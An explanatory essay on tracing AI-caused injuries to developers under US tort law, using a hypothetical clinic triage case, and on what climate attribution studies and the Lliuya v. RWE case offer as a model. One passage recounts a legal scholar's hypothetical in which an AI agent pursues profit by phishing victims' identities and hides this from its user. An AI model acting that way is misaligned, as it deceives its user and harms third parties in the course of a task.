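# Tracing AI harms to the developers responsible: what liability law can learn from climate attribution

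## What an injured person must prove, and against whom

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim money from whoever caused the injury. In the United States, state judges have largely built it case by case, and by default it covers almost any activity that puts other people at risk. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it therefore already covers the companies that make artificial intelligence. It is much less clear how well it will work on them. A claimant has to connect a particular injury to a particular company, and the chain between them may include several other firms, a person who typed the instructions, and a model whose inner workings its own makers cannot fully interpret.

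Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law than write new safety rules, but that few precedents settle whether AI developers or the businesses that use their systems should pay. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

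### Five parties to one injury

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A software firm adapts the model into an assistant that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and a clinic in California buys it. A receptionist there pastes in a message from a patient who describes a tight chest and an aching arm. The assistant marks the message as routine, so the receptionist offers an appointment nine days away. On the fourth day, the patient has a heart attack that does permanent damage. Medical bills, lost earnings and pain come to $1 million.

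Both companies are developers, because one trained the model and the other built the system around it. The clinic is the deployer, the business that uses the system on other people, and the receptionist is the user, who gives the system instructions. The patient chose only the clinic and may not know that software processed the message. Each of the others can argue that someone else was responsible. The model developer sold a general tool and gave no instructions for ranking chest pain. The software firm stated in its contract that a nurse should check every ranking. The clinic trusted a specialist supplier, and the receptionist followed the ranking on the screen.

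### From the injury back to the company

The patient's lawyer must first show whose product was involved. In California poisoning cases, a claimant must name each product and allege that a named defendant made or supplied each toxin, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's model jury instruction on causation. Identification is difficult with software too, because the assistant may send some messages to one company's model and some to another's, and the software firm may delete its logs after a month. The patient can at least ask the clinic, but van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

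The injured person must next prove general causation, meaning that a product of this kind can cause harm of this kind. The idea is most familiar from drug and chemical cases, where the dispute is often over whether a substance can cause a disease in anyone. Here the proof has two links. Doctors already know the first, that late treatment damages the heart. For the second, an engineer would have to test whether this type of assistant underrates cardiac symptoms, ideally by running a few thousand real messages through the same version and comparing its rankings with those of nurses. If the firm has since replaced that version, the test would have to rely on a reconstruction of it.

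To prove specific causation, a claimant must show that the product did harm them. Courts usually apply the but-for test, under which the claim fails if the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. If the receptionist ignores the rankings and gives everybody the first free slot, the assistant's mistake changed nothing and the claim against both developers fails. General Motors made this kind of argument in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), saying that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles with or without a defect in the car. California's Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on that argument.

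The but-for test fails when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. Suppose the clinic also ran a second vendor's tool, which made the same mistake, and a "routine" rating from either tool was enough to postpone the appointment. If only one tool had made the mistake, the patient would still have waited, so each vendor could blame the other and neither would be a but-for cause. California juries therefore consider whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would say it contributed more than trivially. It need not be the only cause. The two tests usually give the same answer, and differ only when several causes would each have been sufficient.

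California has gone further for asbestos. Doctors cannot establish whose fibre started a tumour, so under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) a claimant can prove causation with expert evidence that exposure to the defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor in the *risk* of cancer. A person who came to harm after months of talking to three different chatbots would have a similar problem and could make a similar argument.

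Every harm has an endless chain of factual causes, so judges add a policy limit, the second half of what lawyers call proximate cause. It restricts liability to consequences that are closely enough connected to the conduct, which depends largely on whether they were foreseeable. The clinic case meets this test easily, because delayed care for a heart patient is a foreseeable result of a bad triage tool. Deliberate misuse by a third party is a harder case, because courts now tend to treat it as an intervening cause, which ends the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI companies would struggle to call misuse of their models unforeseeable, because the companies have warned about it so publicly. But they add that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse.

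### How sure a jury must be, and whose evidence it hears

In a civil case, the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

Suppose that of 100 patients like this one, 10 suffer permanent damage if doctors treat them at once and 25 do if treatment comes days late. The delay then causes 15 of the 25 injuries, or 60 percent. That is more than half, so a jury could find that this patient's injury is probably one of the 15. (Climate scientists call the same ratio, 1 − 10/25, the fraction of attributable risk.) If 15 patients would suffer permanent damage even with immediate treatment, the share drops to 40 percent, and the patient loses on the statistics alone, although the delay still injures ten people in every hundred.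 Individual evidence, such as a scan showing when the damage began, may allow the patient to win anyway.

Experts present figures like these to the jury, and California requires expert testimony where causation is beyond common experience. Judges decide which experts the jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the leading case for federal courts, the Supreme Court told trial judges to consider whether the expert's method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. An engineer who had replayed thousands of messages through the assistant could address most of these points, unlike one who had read a single transcript and pronounced the model unsafe.

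Since December 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has stated explicitly that the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. *Rule 702 Expert Testimony After the 2023 Amendments* explains that a sound method is not enough, because the judge must also check that the expert applied it reliably to the facts of the case. The committee behind the change also had forensic evidence in mind, and in its notes it warns experts not to claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective. JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify* concludes that experts should disclose their error rate. This advice is relevant to anyone who plans to testify that one model is secretly derived from another.

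California has its own rules for admitting expert testimony. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a small maker of dental implants claimed that a mishandled clinical trial had cost it between roughly $200 million and more than $1 billion in profits. Its expert reached that range by comparing the company with the industry's leaders. The state's Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of that testimony. Trial judges must exclude opinions that rest on material no expert could reasonably rely on, on reasoning the material does not support, or on speculation. A new scientific technique must also be generally accepted among specialists.

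### Carelessness, defects and dangerous activities

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the injury. Courts look at industry standards, expert opinion and any safety statute the defendant broke. The patient might be able to show that the software firm was careless if its competitors all send patients with chest pain straight to a nurse. A claim against the model developer is harder to prove, because the patient would have to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and that would have changed this one ranking.

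Product liability concerns what a company sold rather than how the company behaved. A manufacturer is liable for an item that departs from its own design, for a defective design and for inadequate warnings. Only the first kind of liability is fully strict. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, issued its Third Restatement of product liability law. Since then many courts have judged designs by weighing risk against utility, which is closer to negligence, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes. The claimant may also first have to establish that software is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that software was most often not considered a product unless it came inside a physical object. In July 2026 courts were still unsure whether AI models were products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood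 and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a campaign group's summary of a model bill that would settle the question in claimants' favour.

A defendant that carries out an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. *Applying Attribution* (Kysar and Soparkar, 2023) sets out the modern test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A triage assistant would almost certainly not meet this test. Training the most powerful models might conceivably meet it, but judges rarely recognize new abnormally dangerous activities, and they seldom apply the rule to objects that have left the maker's control.

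Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The patient must still prove, with admissible evidence, which model was involved, that such a system can cause this kind of injury, and that it did so in this case. Damages must also still be divided among those liable. Lawmakers who want to make causation easier to prove need a different rule, such as the presumptions that European legislators have adopted.

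The law professor Gabriel Weil, the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, starts from the narrow scope of negligence trials. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects AI cases to be similarly narrow, so a company that ran the standard safety checks would probably win, even if nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe. Bystanders would bear the loss, and unlike customers, they cannot take their business elsewhere. If developers had to pay for the harm whether or not they were negligent, they would have a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard practice.

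Weil's main example is an AI agent that is told to start a profitable internet business and does so by stealing identities through phishing emails, which it hides from its user. The user is blameless, and the victims may be unable to name any precaution that would have prevented the thefts. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would make the model developer liable if the system's conduct would be a tort when done by a human, and if neither the user nor any firm that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The clinic's patient might well benefit from this rule. A nurse who filed those symptoms as routine would probably be negligent, so the case would depend on what the clinic and the software firm could have foreseen.

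The main objection is that AI is too varied for a single rule. Henderson (2026) writes in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot do not pose the same danger. Henderson adds that negligence and product liability have long absorbed new technologies, and that no theory of tort justifies one system for AI and another for everything else. The difference in danger is a strong argument against a rule for all AI, but a weaker one against Weil, whose dynamite analogy in *Your AI Breaks It?* concerns only the most advanced systems. The argument against a separate system for AI is a more serious problem for the Rhode Island bill. Under the bill, the patient could recover from a blameless developer for a machine's mistake, but no comparable rule would make the blameless publisher of a triage handbook liable.

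*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) identifies a problem with making a developer pay automatically whenever a safety feature fails to do what its designers intended. Under that rule, adding the feature creates the liability, which amounts to a "perfection tax" on trying to make a product safer. Weil's version largely avoids this problem, because the developer would pay for the harm with or without the feature and so gains from anything that prevents it.

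### Dividing one million dollars

Suppose the jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the software firm, 30 percent to the clinic (which is legally responsible for its receptionist), 20 percent to the model developer and 10 percent to the patient, who waited two days before writing. Comparative negligence reduces the patient's damages by 10 percent, to $900,000. Some states bar the claim entirely once the claimant's share of the fault reaches or passes half.

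With several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, which here is $400,000, $300,000 or $200,000. If the software firm is bankrupt, the patient goes without its $400,000. With joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full $900,000 from the model developer, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. In negligence cases, California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the million is economic loss, the model developer could have to pay $540,000 of that plus a fifth of the remaining $400,000, for a total of $620,000, although it bears only 20 percent of the fault. A rich defendant is therefore worth suing even if it is far removed from the injury and its share of the fault is small.

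No instrument measures these percentages. Kysar and Soparkar note that when several wrongdoers together cause one harm, the traditional American rule requires a defendant who wants to pay less to show how the harm should be divided. In some groundwater pollution cases involving many companies, courts have divided the damages by market share.

### Why climate cases are a useful comparison

Claimants in climate lawsuits have faced all of these problems on a larger scale. The contributors number in the billions, and the path from an oil well to a flooded street runs through refineries, car engines, the atmosphere and the weather. The defendants deny that anyone can trace a given loss to them, and some judges have been receptive. In 2021, a federal appeals court rejected New York City's suit against five oil companies, remarking that "every single person who uses gas and electricity" contributes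 to global warming. Most of the emissions come from customers burning the fuel, so the dispute over whether a producer is responsible for its customers' emissions closely resembles the one over whether a model developer is responsible for what users do. Climate claimants have responded with a method for calculating one company's contribution to a particular loss, but AI claimants have no comparable method.

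In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) expects AI harms to be easier to trace than climate harms, because it is extremely difficult to tie a climate loss to a specific emission, while an AI injury will more often lead back to an identifiable system and the people behind it. That seems right for the clinic, where a log may quickly settle the question, but doubtful for the stolen bank login.

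The climate method is not secure in American courts either. The latest edition of the judges' reference manual on scientific evidence was the first to include a chapter on climate. In February 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research office of the federal courts, removed the chapter after more than two dozen Republican-appointed attorneys general objected, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026). The National Academies, which produce the manual with the Center, later withdrew it too, and said they were reviewing their own procedures, not the validity of climate science, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges*. The manual only informs judges, who still rule on each expert's testimony themselves.

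## From one company's emissions to a measured loss

An end-to-end attribution is a calculation that links one emitter's output to a particular loss. The best-known example is *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, *Nature*, April 2025), which estimated that the extreme heat caused by Chevron's emissions very likely cost the world economy between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. (Climate scientists use "very likely" for a 90 percent range.) Callahan and Mankin worked out how much greenhouse gas Chevron's products had put into the air, how much that gas had warmed the planet, how much hotter the hottest days had become in each region, and how the extra heat had affected incomes.

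### The ledger

The emissions figures come from Carbon Majors, a public database that grew out of the work of Richard Heede, a co-founder of the Climate Accountability Institute. In 2014 Heede published the first systematic study linking individual fuel producers to the emissions from burning their products. To calculate a company's emissions, the compilers find out how much oil, gas and coal it produced, mostly from its own regulatory filings, and multiply each quantity by a standard emission factor, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that a barrel or a tonne gives off.

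The totals include a company's direct emissions (scope 1) and those from burning the fuel it sold (part of scope 3). They exclude emissions from the energy a company buys (scope 2) and from leaks and spills. Early records are also patchy, so Callahan and Mankin consider the totals conservative. By this count, Chevron's production from 1920 to 2020 released 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon, more than any other investor-owned company's. The total for state-owned Saudi Aramco was 16.6 billion.

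Few other industries could settle identification this well. A claimant does not need to know whose petrol was in which car, because the ledger covers everything the company ever reported selling.

### The world without Chevron

Callahan and Mankin fed the emissions into FaIR, a simple climate model that reproduces the behaviour of much larger ones with a few equations. They ran it with all human emissions up to 2020, then again without Chevron's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference between the two temperature curves is Chevron's contribution, about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming by 2020. This leave-one-out experiment is a numerical version of the but-for test. As a check, they compared the warming in their full simulation for the 2010s, 1.05°C, with the best estimate of the United Nations' climate science panel, 1.07°C.

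FaIR produces a single global temperature, but the damage from heat depends on local temperatures. Callahan and Mankin therefore used 80 runs of full-scale climate models to calculate how much the five hottest days of the year warm in each state or province for every degree of global warming. Multiplying that ratio by the global warming attributed to a company gives the local warming attributed to it. ExxonMobil's emissions, for example, made those five days 0.036°C hotter on average across the world's regions.

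The last step turns heat into money. It relies on an equation from an earlier paper, Callahan and Mankin (2022), *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth*, which they fitted to regional growth figures for 1979 to 2016. Stripped to the part that matters here, it is

growth = β₁ × H + β₂ × (H × T) + other terms,

where H is the temperature of the five hottest days and T is the region's average temperature over the year. One extra degree of H therefore changes growth by β₁ + β₂T. The effect is roughly zero where the average is 14°C, and it grows as regions get warmer, until in the tropics each degree costs more than one percentage point of growth. Take a hypothetical tropical province with an economy of $100 billion. If ExxonMobil made its hottest days 0.036°C hotter, it would lose at least 0.036 percent of its output that year, or $36 million. Economies then catch up over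 two or three years, as farmers replant and people return to work, and the calculation allows for that.

The loss from Chevron's emissions, added up over every region and 30 years, is $1.98 trillion. For all 111 companies the figure is $28 trillion, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The five largest emitters together cut annual income per head by more than 1 percent across South America, Africa and Southeast Asia, and by much less in the United States and Europe, where four of the five have their headquarters.

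The ranges come from repeating the loss calculation 10,000 times. On each pass the computer drew one version of every step at random.

| Step | Why the answer is uncertain | Versions to draw from |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions to global warming | How much carbon oceans and land absorb, and how strongly the planet responds | 1,001 model settings |
| Global warming to local heat | Climate models disagree, and weather varies by chance | 80 model runs |
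| Local heat to growth | The equation rests on a limited sample of regions and years | 1,000 re-estimates |
| Growth to dollars | Many poor regions have no income figures, so night-time lights seen from satellites help to fill the gaps | 250 re-estimates |

For each of the five largest emitters, even the 99 percent range stays above zero. That would easily satisfy a court that asks only whether harm was more likely than not. But the emissions ledger and the form of the damage equation were the same in every pass, so the ranges show how uncertain the loss is assuming both are right.

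Callahan and Mankin also applied the method to single events, by letting a company's emissions change the temperature in only one year. They put Chevron's share of the losses from the 2012 heat wave in the United States at $28.8 billion, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For Russia in 2010, the estimate was a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range ran from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Both estimates are for one place and one year, but they use the average response to heat of regions worldwide. That is good evidence of general causation, but a claimant who has to prove specific causation would still want local records of the heat's effects.

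### Why one tonne is as good as another

Greenhouse gases mix throughout the atmosphere, and carbon dioxide stays there for thousands of years, as Callahan and Mankin point out in a slide presentation of the study. A tonne from a Texas refinery therefore warms Oregon as much as a tonne released in Shanghai on the same day. The calculation depends on this, because it uses a company's total emissions without tracing molecules from the well to the heat wave.

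The age of emissions makes some difference, because oceans and forests have had longer to absorb older ones, and methane behaves differently from carbon dioxide. Climate models can account for both, but not for aerosols, the fine particles that also come from burning fuel. Aerosols cool the climate near where people release them, by an amount that depends on the filter in each chimney. Together they offset about 10 percent of the fossil fuel sector's warming, but nobody can yet attribute that cooling to individual companies.

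An AI system's outputs are more like the particles than the gas. A wrong ranking from the clinic's triage assistant injures one patient in one place, and a thousand other rankings may injure nobody. That can make the injury easier to trace, but it rules out estimating harm by multiplying a developer's total output by a standard factor.

### One heat wave in the Pacific Northwest

Most climate scientists who study causation start with a disaster and ask how much climate change contributed to it, which is called event attribution. In June 2021 a heat wave broke records across the northwestern United States and western Canada. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) includes the American part in its analysis of 213 heat waves.

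The researchers averaged the temperature over the affected states for 26 to 30 June, and for the same five days in every year since 1950. They fitted these averages to a statistical curve for extremes that shifts as the planet warms, then used the curve to estimate the chance of such heat in the climate of 2021 and in that of 1850 to 1900. They repeated the analysis with a second set of observations and with climate models. Their central estimate was that warming had made the event more than 10,000 times more likely, and the lower end of the 95 percent range was 7 times more likely.

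If such heat now comes once in 1,000 years, a cautious estimate is that it would have come once in 7,000 years before industrialization. The fraction of attributable risk is then 1 minus 1/7, or 86 percent. An earlier analysis of the same heat wave found a ratio of at least 150, which gives at least 99.3 percent, and a ratio of 10,000 gives 99.99 percent. Any ratio above 2 puts the fraction above one half, so the choice among these ratios hardly matters to a jury. For some heat waves the fraction is below one half. Warming made the Indian heat wave of May 2006 only 22 percent more likely, which gives a fraction of 18 percent.

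Callahan and Mankin do not calculate the loss due to climate change by multiplying the damage by the fraction, because the damage from a heat wave often depends on how hot it gets and not on how rare it was. The original proposal for climate liability, in 2003, did something close to that multiplication. If warming had tripled the risk of a flood, those who caused the warming would owe two-thirds of the harm. Quilcaille and colleagues also found that warming had made the 2021 event 3.1°C hotter. Multiplying by the fraction attributes at least 86 percent of the deaths to climate change. The alternative is to estimate how many people would have died in a heat wave 3.1°C cooler, which is surely more than zero, and attribute only the additional deaths to climate change. A defendant will prefer the alternative, and it seems the better method for deaths.

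Quilcaille and colleagues then estimated the contributions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, again by removing each one's emissions from a climate model. These producers account for 0.67°C of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023 and about half of the extra heat in the heat waves. Saudi Aramco's emissions made the average heat wave 0.04°C hotter, according to Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves*.

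The result that drew most attention was that emissions from the coal company Elgaugol, the smallest producer on the list, were enough on their own to make 16 of the heat waves at least 10,000 times more likely. The multiple is so large because those heat waves were extremely unlikely in the old climate. For example, a heat wave might have had a one-in-a-billion chance then and a one-in-a-hundred chance now. A company responsible for a thousandth of that increase would have added a chance of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original risk but only 0.1 percent of today's risk. Both figures are correct, but a jury that has to divide responsibility needs the company's share of today's risk.

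The probabilities are uncertain because extreme heat waves are rare and the records are short, and Scientific American noted that the uncertainty is high in many instances. Coverage is also uneven. Only nine of the 226 heat waves the team started with were in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, because the disaster database they used has few reports from those regions. The team dropped nine events because the curve fitted them badly, and eight of those were in India. The lead author told *Nature*, in remarks that Gizmodo quoted, "I cannot as a scientist assign legal responsibilities for these events."

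### When the shares do not add up

Leaving one company out gives shares that add up to the total loss if harm rises in proportion to emissions. Suppose, however, that damage is the square of emissions and that two firms emit one unit each. Together they cause damage of 4. Without one of them the damage would be 1, so removing either firm avoids 3. If each paid for the damage its removal would avoid, they would pay 6 in total, more than the whole loss. Another method is to start with no emissions and add one firm, which causes damage of 1. If each firm paid only that amount, they would pay 2 in total, and the victims would bear the other half of the loss.

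The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide a coalition's gains among its members. It averages a firm's contribution over every order in which the firms could be added. Here each firm comes first in one order, adding 1, and second in the other, adding 3. Its share is the average, 2, and the two shares add up to 4.

The same arithmetic applies to the clinic with two triage tools, where a mistake by either was enough to delay the patient's appointment. Removing one tool avoids none of the $1 million loss, but whichever tool is added first causes all of it. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so it assigns each vendor $500,000. It only divides the loss, however, and a court would first have to accept, perhaps under the substantial factor test, that both vendors were causes.

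With 180 producers, there are too many possible orders to compute them all, so Quilcaille and colleagues averaged only two cases, the company arriving first and the company arriving last. For two firms this shortcut gives exactly the Shapley value, but for more it may not. If three firms emit one unit each and damage is the cube of emissions, the total damage is 27. The first firm adds 1 and the last adds 19, so the shortcut assigns 10 to each firm and 30 in all, whereas the Shapley value assigns 9 to each. The team checked whether the shares added up to the total probability of each heat wave, and they did for every heat wave except one in Cyprus in 2022, which the team removed.

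In the economic study, adding up losses calculated separately for each emitter only slightly overstates their combined loss. Callahan and Mankin found that losses rise almost linearly with emissions, by about $834 billion for each additional percentage point of the global total. The separate losses of the five largest emitters sum to $9.4 trillion, compared with about $9 trillion when all five are removed at once. Harms with a threshold, such as a missed heart attack, are much less linear.

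### Objections, and how far the replies go

Chevron's customers burned most of this carbon, so the same tonnes could also be attributed to drivers and power stations. Callahan acknowledges this in a slide presentation: "One person's Scope 3 emissions are another person's Scope 1 emissions." Quilcaille and colleagues reply that they follow established corporate accounting standards, and that their choice does not settle who is responsible. Legally, it does not have to, because one harm can have several causes. Double counting becomes a problem when liability is apportioned, because someone must then ensure that a refinery and an airline do not both pay in full for the same fuel.

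A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that if Chevron had never drilled, its competitors would have sold at least some of the missing oil. Callahan and Mankin hold markets constant, and say their experiment could equally describe a world in which Chevron produced the fuel and then cleaned up the emissions. That is coherent as science, but courts apply the but-for test to a defendant's wrongful conduct. If the alleged wrong is that a company misled the public about its product, the relevant world is one in which it told the truth. Someone would have to estimate how much less fuel people would have burned in that world, and climate models can't provide that estimate.

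The measured loss also depends on when the count begins. For a company responsible for 5 percent of global emissions, the loss is $4.2 trillion if the count begins in 1850. It is $3.3 trillion if the count begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil's own scientists reported their first successful projection of global warming, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990, around when a scientific consensus formed. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice to judges and juries. Negligence depends on what a defendant could foresee, so a court would probably pick one of the later dates, which would reduce the total by a fifth or more.

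The dispute over the damage equation is the most serious. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Roger Pielke Jr. (2026) reran the study with the original data and code. Pielke is a long-standing critic of this kind of research, but anyone can check his main complaint with algebra. The equation multiplies the heat of the hottest days by the region's average temperature. If the hottest days are at 35°C and the average rises by 0.1 degrees, the product rises by 3.5. In Kelvin, the same days are at 308 and the product rises by 30.8, although the weather is identical. In the full equation, separate terms for average temperature cancel this difference. Pielke found that the loss calculation did not cancel it, and that the $28 trillion loss became $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin.

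A loss in dollars cannot depend on the choice of thermometer. If Pielke has reproduced the calculation correctly, the published total is wrong. Correcting this dependence alone reduced the total by about 90 percent, to $3 trillion.

Pielke reports three more errors. The study measured growth in US dollars, so a currency crash looked like a collapse in production. The figures for Honduras switched to a new source in 2001, which made output in 14 regions appear to jump by 76 to 395 percent. Those 14 data points, out of more than 20,000, account for a third of the $28 trillion. The third error, a misalignment of years, made the total too small, and fixing it alone raises the total to $39 trillion. With all four errors corrected, the results range from a gain of $5 trillion to a loss of $2 trillion. Pielke wants both the 2022 and 2025 papers retracted and has invited Callahan and Mankin to respond.

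Other damage estimates have also been challenged. Another *Nature* study was retracted by its authors in December 2025 after critics found problems with its economic data and methods. In a statement from PIK (2025), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, they broadly accepted the criticisms but said their qualitative conclusions held in a revised version. AEI's *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* describes a broader argument by Curtin and Burgess that historical growth data cannot reveal the effect of climate at all. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* counters that challenge and correction are how good science works.

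There is independent evidence that heat lowers incomes. *Climate Shocks and the Distribution of Income and Wealth* (2026) used national data and a different measure of heat, and estimated that each additional day above 30°C reduces income growth by 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points, with the losses fading within one or two years. This supports the direction of Callahan and Mankin's result and the rebound they assumed, but not the $28 trillion estimate.

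A judge who asks about a method's error rate, as *Daubert* suggests, would have good reason to exclude the dollar figures for now. The earlier steps are stronger, because none of Pielke's four corrections affects the ledger, the warming or the local heat. A claimant could use those steps and replace the growth equation with its own bills for hospital care or a sea wall. Callahan and Mankin themselves say that some losses call for local cost estimates. Researchers have also begun to attribute physical losses. *The Biggest Carbon Polluters Are to Blame* (Bolster, 2026) reports on a study of how the largest producers' emissions affected water in the American West, including the Colorado River basin.

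The study leaves out the wealth that fossil fuels have created. Its imaginary world without Chevron's emissions still has all the energy Chevron sold, so the losses are gross, not net. Callahan and Mankin answer that customers have already paid the companies well for the benefits, and that a drug maker who fails to warn of side effects is not excused because the drug works. They add that the worst losses fall on people who have benefited least. Their reply is persuasive for a farmer in the tropics who has never owned a car, but less so for an American county that runs on petrol. A court may also consider benefits earlier in a case, when it weighs a product's risks against its usefulness to decide whether anyone is liable.

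Chevron has also challenged the study's independence. In September 2025 it asked the judge in Multnomah County's suit over the 2021 heat wave to strike references to the study and to a second *Nature* paper, on wildfire smoke, arguing that the county's lead lawyer, Roger Worthington, had hidden a role in both. Clark (2025), in *Chevron*, reported that the wildfire paper's acknowledgments list "partial support" from Worthington, which makes the evidence stronger for that paper. For the heat study, Chevron pointed to early drafts on the website of Worthington's law firm. Those drafts are little evidence of a hidden role, since the Vermont legislature also had a draft on file (Callahan and Mankin, 2024). The published study lists funding from the National Science Foundation and Dartmouth College and declares no competing interests.

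The judge found too little evidence of fraud and denied the motion in October 2025, but said that reliance on the two studies "will carry absolutely no weight", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *County of Multnomah v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

The field is small, and its roles overlap. Heede helped Callahan and Mankin with the emissions data, co-authored the heat wave study, and submitted an expert declaration in the Oregon case. A defence lawyer will raise this at trial. The best protection against such suspicion is work that an opponent can repeat. Callahan and Mankin published their data and code, so Pielke could test the calculation in Kelvin.

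## The Peruvian farmer who sued RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya is a farmer and mountain guide who co-owns a house in Huaraz, a city in the Peruvian Andes. About 25 kilometres away, a natural wall of rubble holds back Palcacocha, a lake of glacier meltwater. The wall broke in 1941, and the flood killed several thousand people. In November 2015 Lliuya sued RWE, a German power company, in its home city of Essen. He argued that RWE's emissions had helped melt the glacier and raise the lake, and that the company should pay part of the cost of protecting his house from another flood.

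The case lasted almost ten years. On 28 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm (Oberlandesgericht Hamm, 2025) rejected the claim because the house was in too little danger. But the judges also concluded that a large emitter can, in principle, owe a property owner on another continent a share of such costs. No German higher court had taken that view before, according to *Haftung für globale Emissionen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a briefing by the German parliament's research service.

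### A claim for 0.38 percent

Lliuya did not ask RWE to pay for everything. His lawyers used Heede's 2014 ledger and its successor to estimate the company's share of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions since 1965, and asked for the same share of the bill. The estimate began at 0.47 percent and had fallen to 0.38 percent by the final hearing. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts the sum at roughly €17,000, which implies that the protection work would cost about €4.5 million in all. (If the €17,000 goes back to the original 0.47 percent, the total is nearer €3.6 million. The court blacked out the amounts in the published judgment.)

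RWE's percentage depends on whether its emissions are measured against industrial emissions or all carbon dioxide emissions. Industrial sources account for about 63 percent of all carbon dioxide emissions, so RWE's share of the total is about 0.24 percent, and it would owe less than €11,000 on that basis. The judges mentioned both percentages but did not have to choose between them.

Lliuya was in effect asking for several liability, and RWE's share was so small that even a win would leave him with most of the cost. Every emitter in the ledger accounted for less than 3.6 percent, so he would have had to win at least 14 such cases to recover half the cost. RWE argued that his personal stake was smaller still, because he could claim only for costs that fell on him and the city might divide the bill among its 50,000 or so residents. If the total were €4.5 million, each resident would owe €90,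 and RWE's share of that would be 34 cents. The judges replied that nobody yet knew what the work would cost, so they could not dismiss the claim as trivial.

As a fallback, Lliuya asked RWE to lower the lake in proportion to its share. His lawyers put this at 81,780 cubic metres, which is still 0.47 percent of the 17.4 million they said the lake held. RWE said the existing siphons could remove more than that in a day, and both sides agreed that taking out so little water would not end the danger. A 0.38 percent share is useful as a contribution to the price of a dam, but doing only that fraction of the physical work would protect nobody.

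### Essen's objections and Hamm's answers

The Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim in December 2016, mainly because it saw no causal link. The appeal judges in Hamm disagreed on every point, but at a stage when they had to take Lliuya's allegations as true. In a German civil case, judges first ask whether the claimant would win if everything he alleges were correct, and only then hear evidence on the disputed facts.

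The Essen court applied the but-for test and found that the flood danger would still exist without RWE's emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm instead asked whether the danger would be the same. Lliuya argued that every fraction of a degree melts more ice, so without RWE's emissions the lake would be lower and the threat smaller. The emissions were therefore a necessary condition of the threat in its present form, although they could not have produced it alone.

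This answer works largely because Lliuya sued before any flood. He was complaining of a risk, which can be slightly larger or smaller. Suppose the chance of a flood reaching the house is 1 percent and warming accounts for all of it. RWE's 0.38 percent share of that is about one chance in 26,000, which is small but not zero. After a flood, a court would ask whether the water would have reached the house without RWE's emissions, and the water almost certainly would have. The owner would then have to show that RWE made the flood measurably deeper, or ask for a relaxed causation rule like California's for asbestos.

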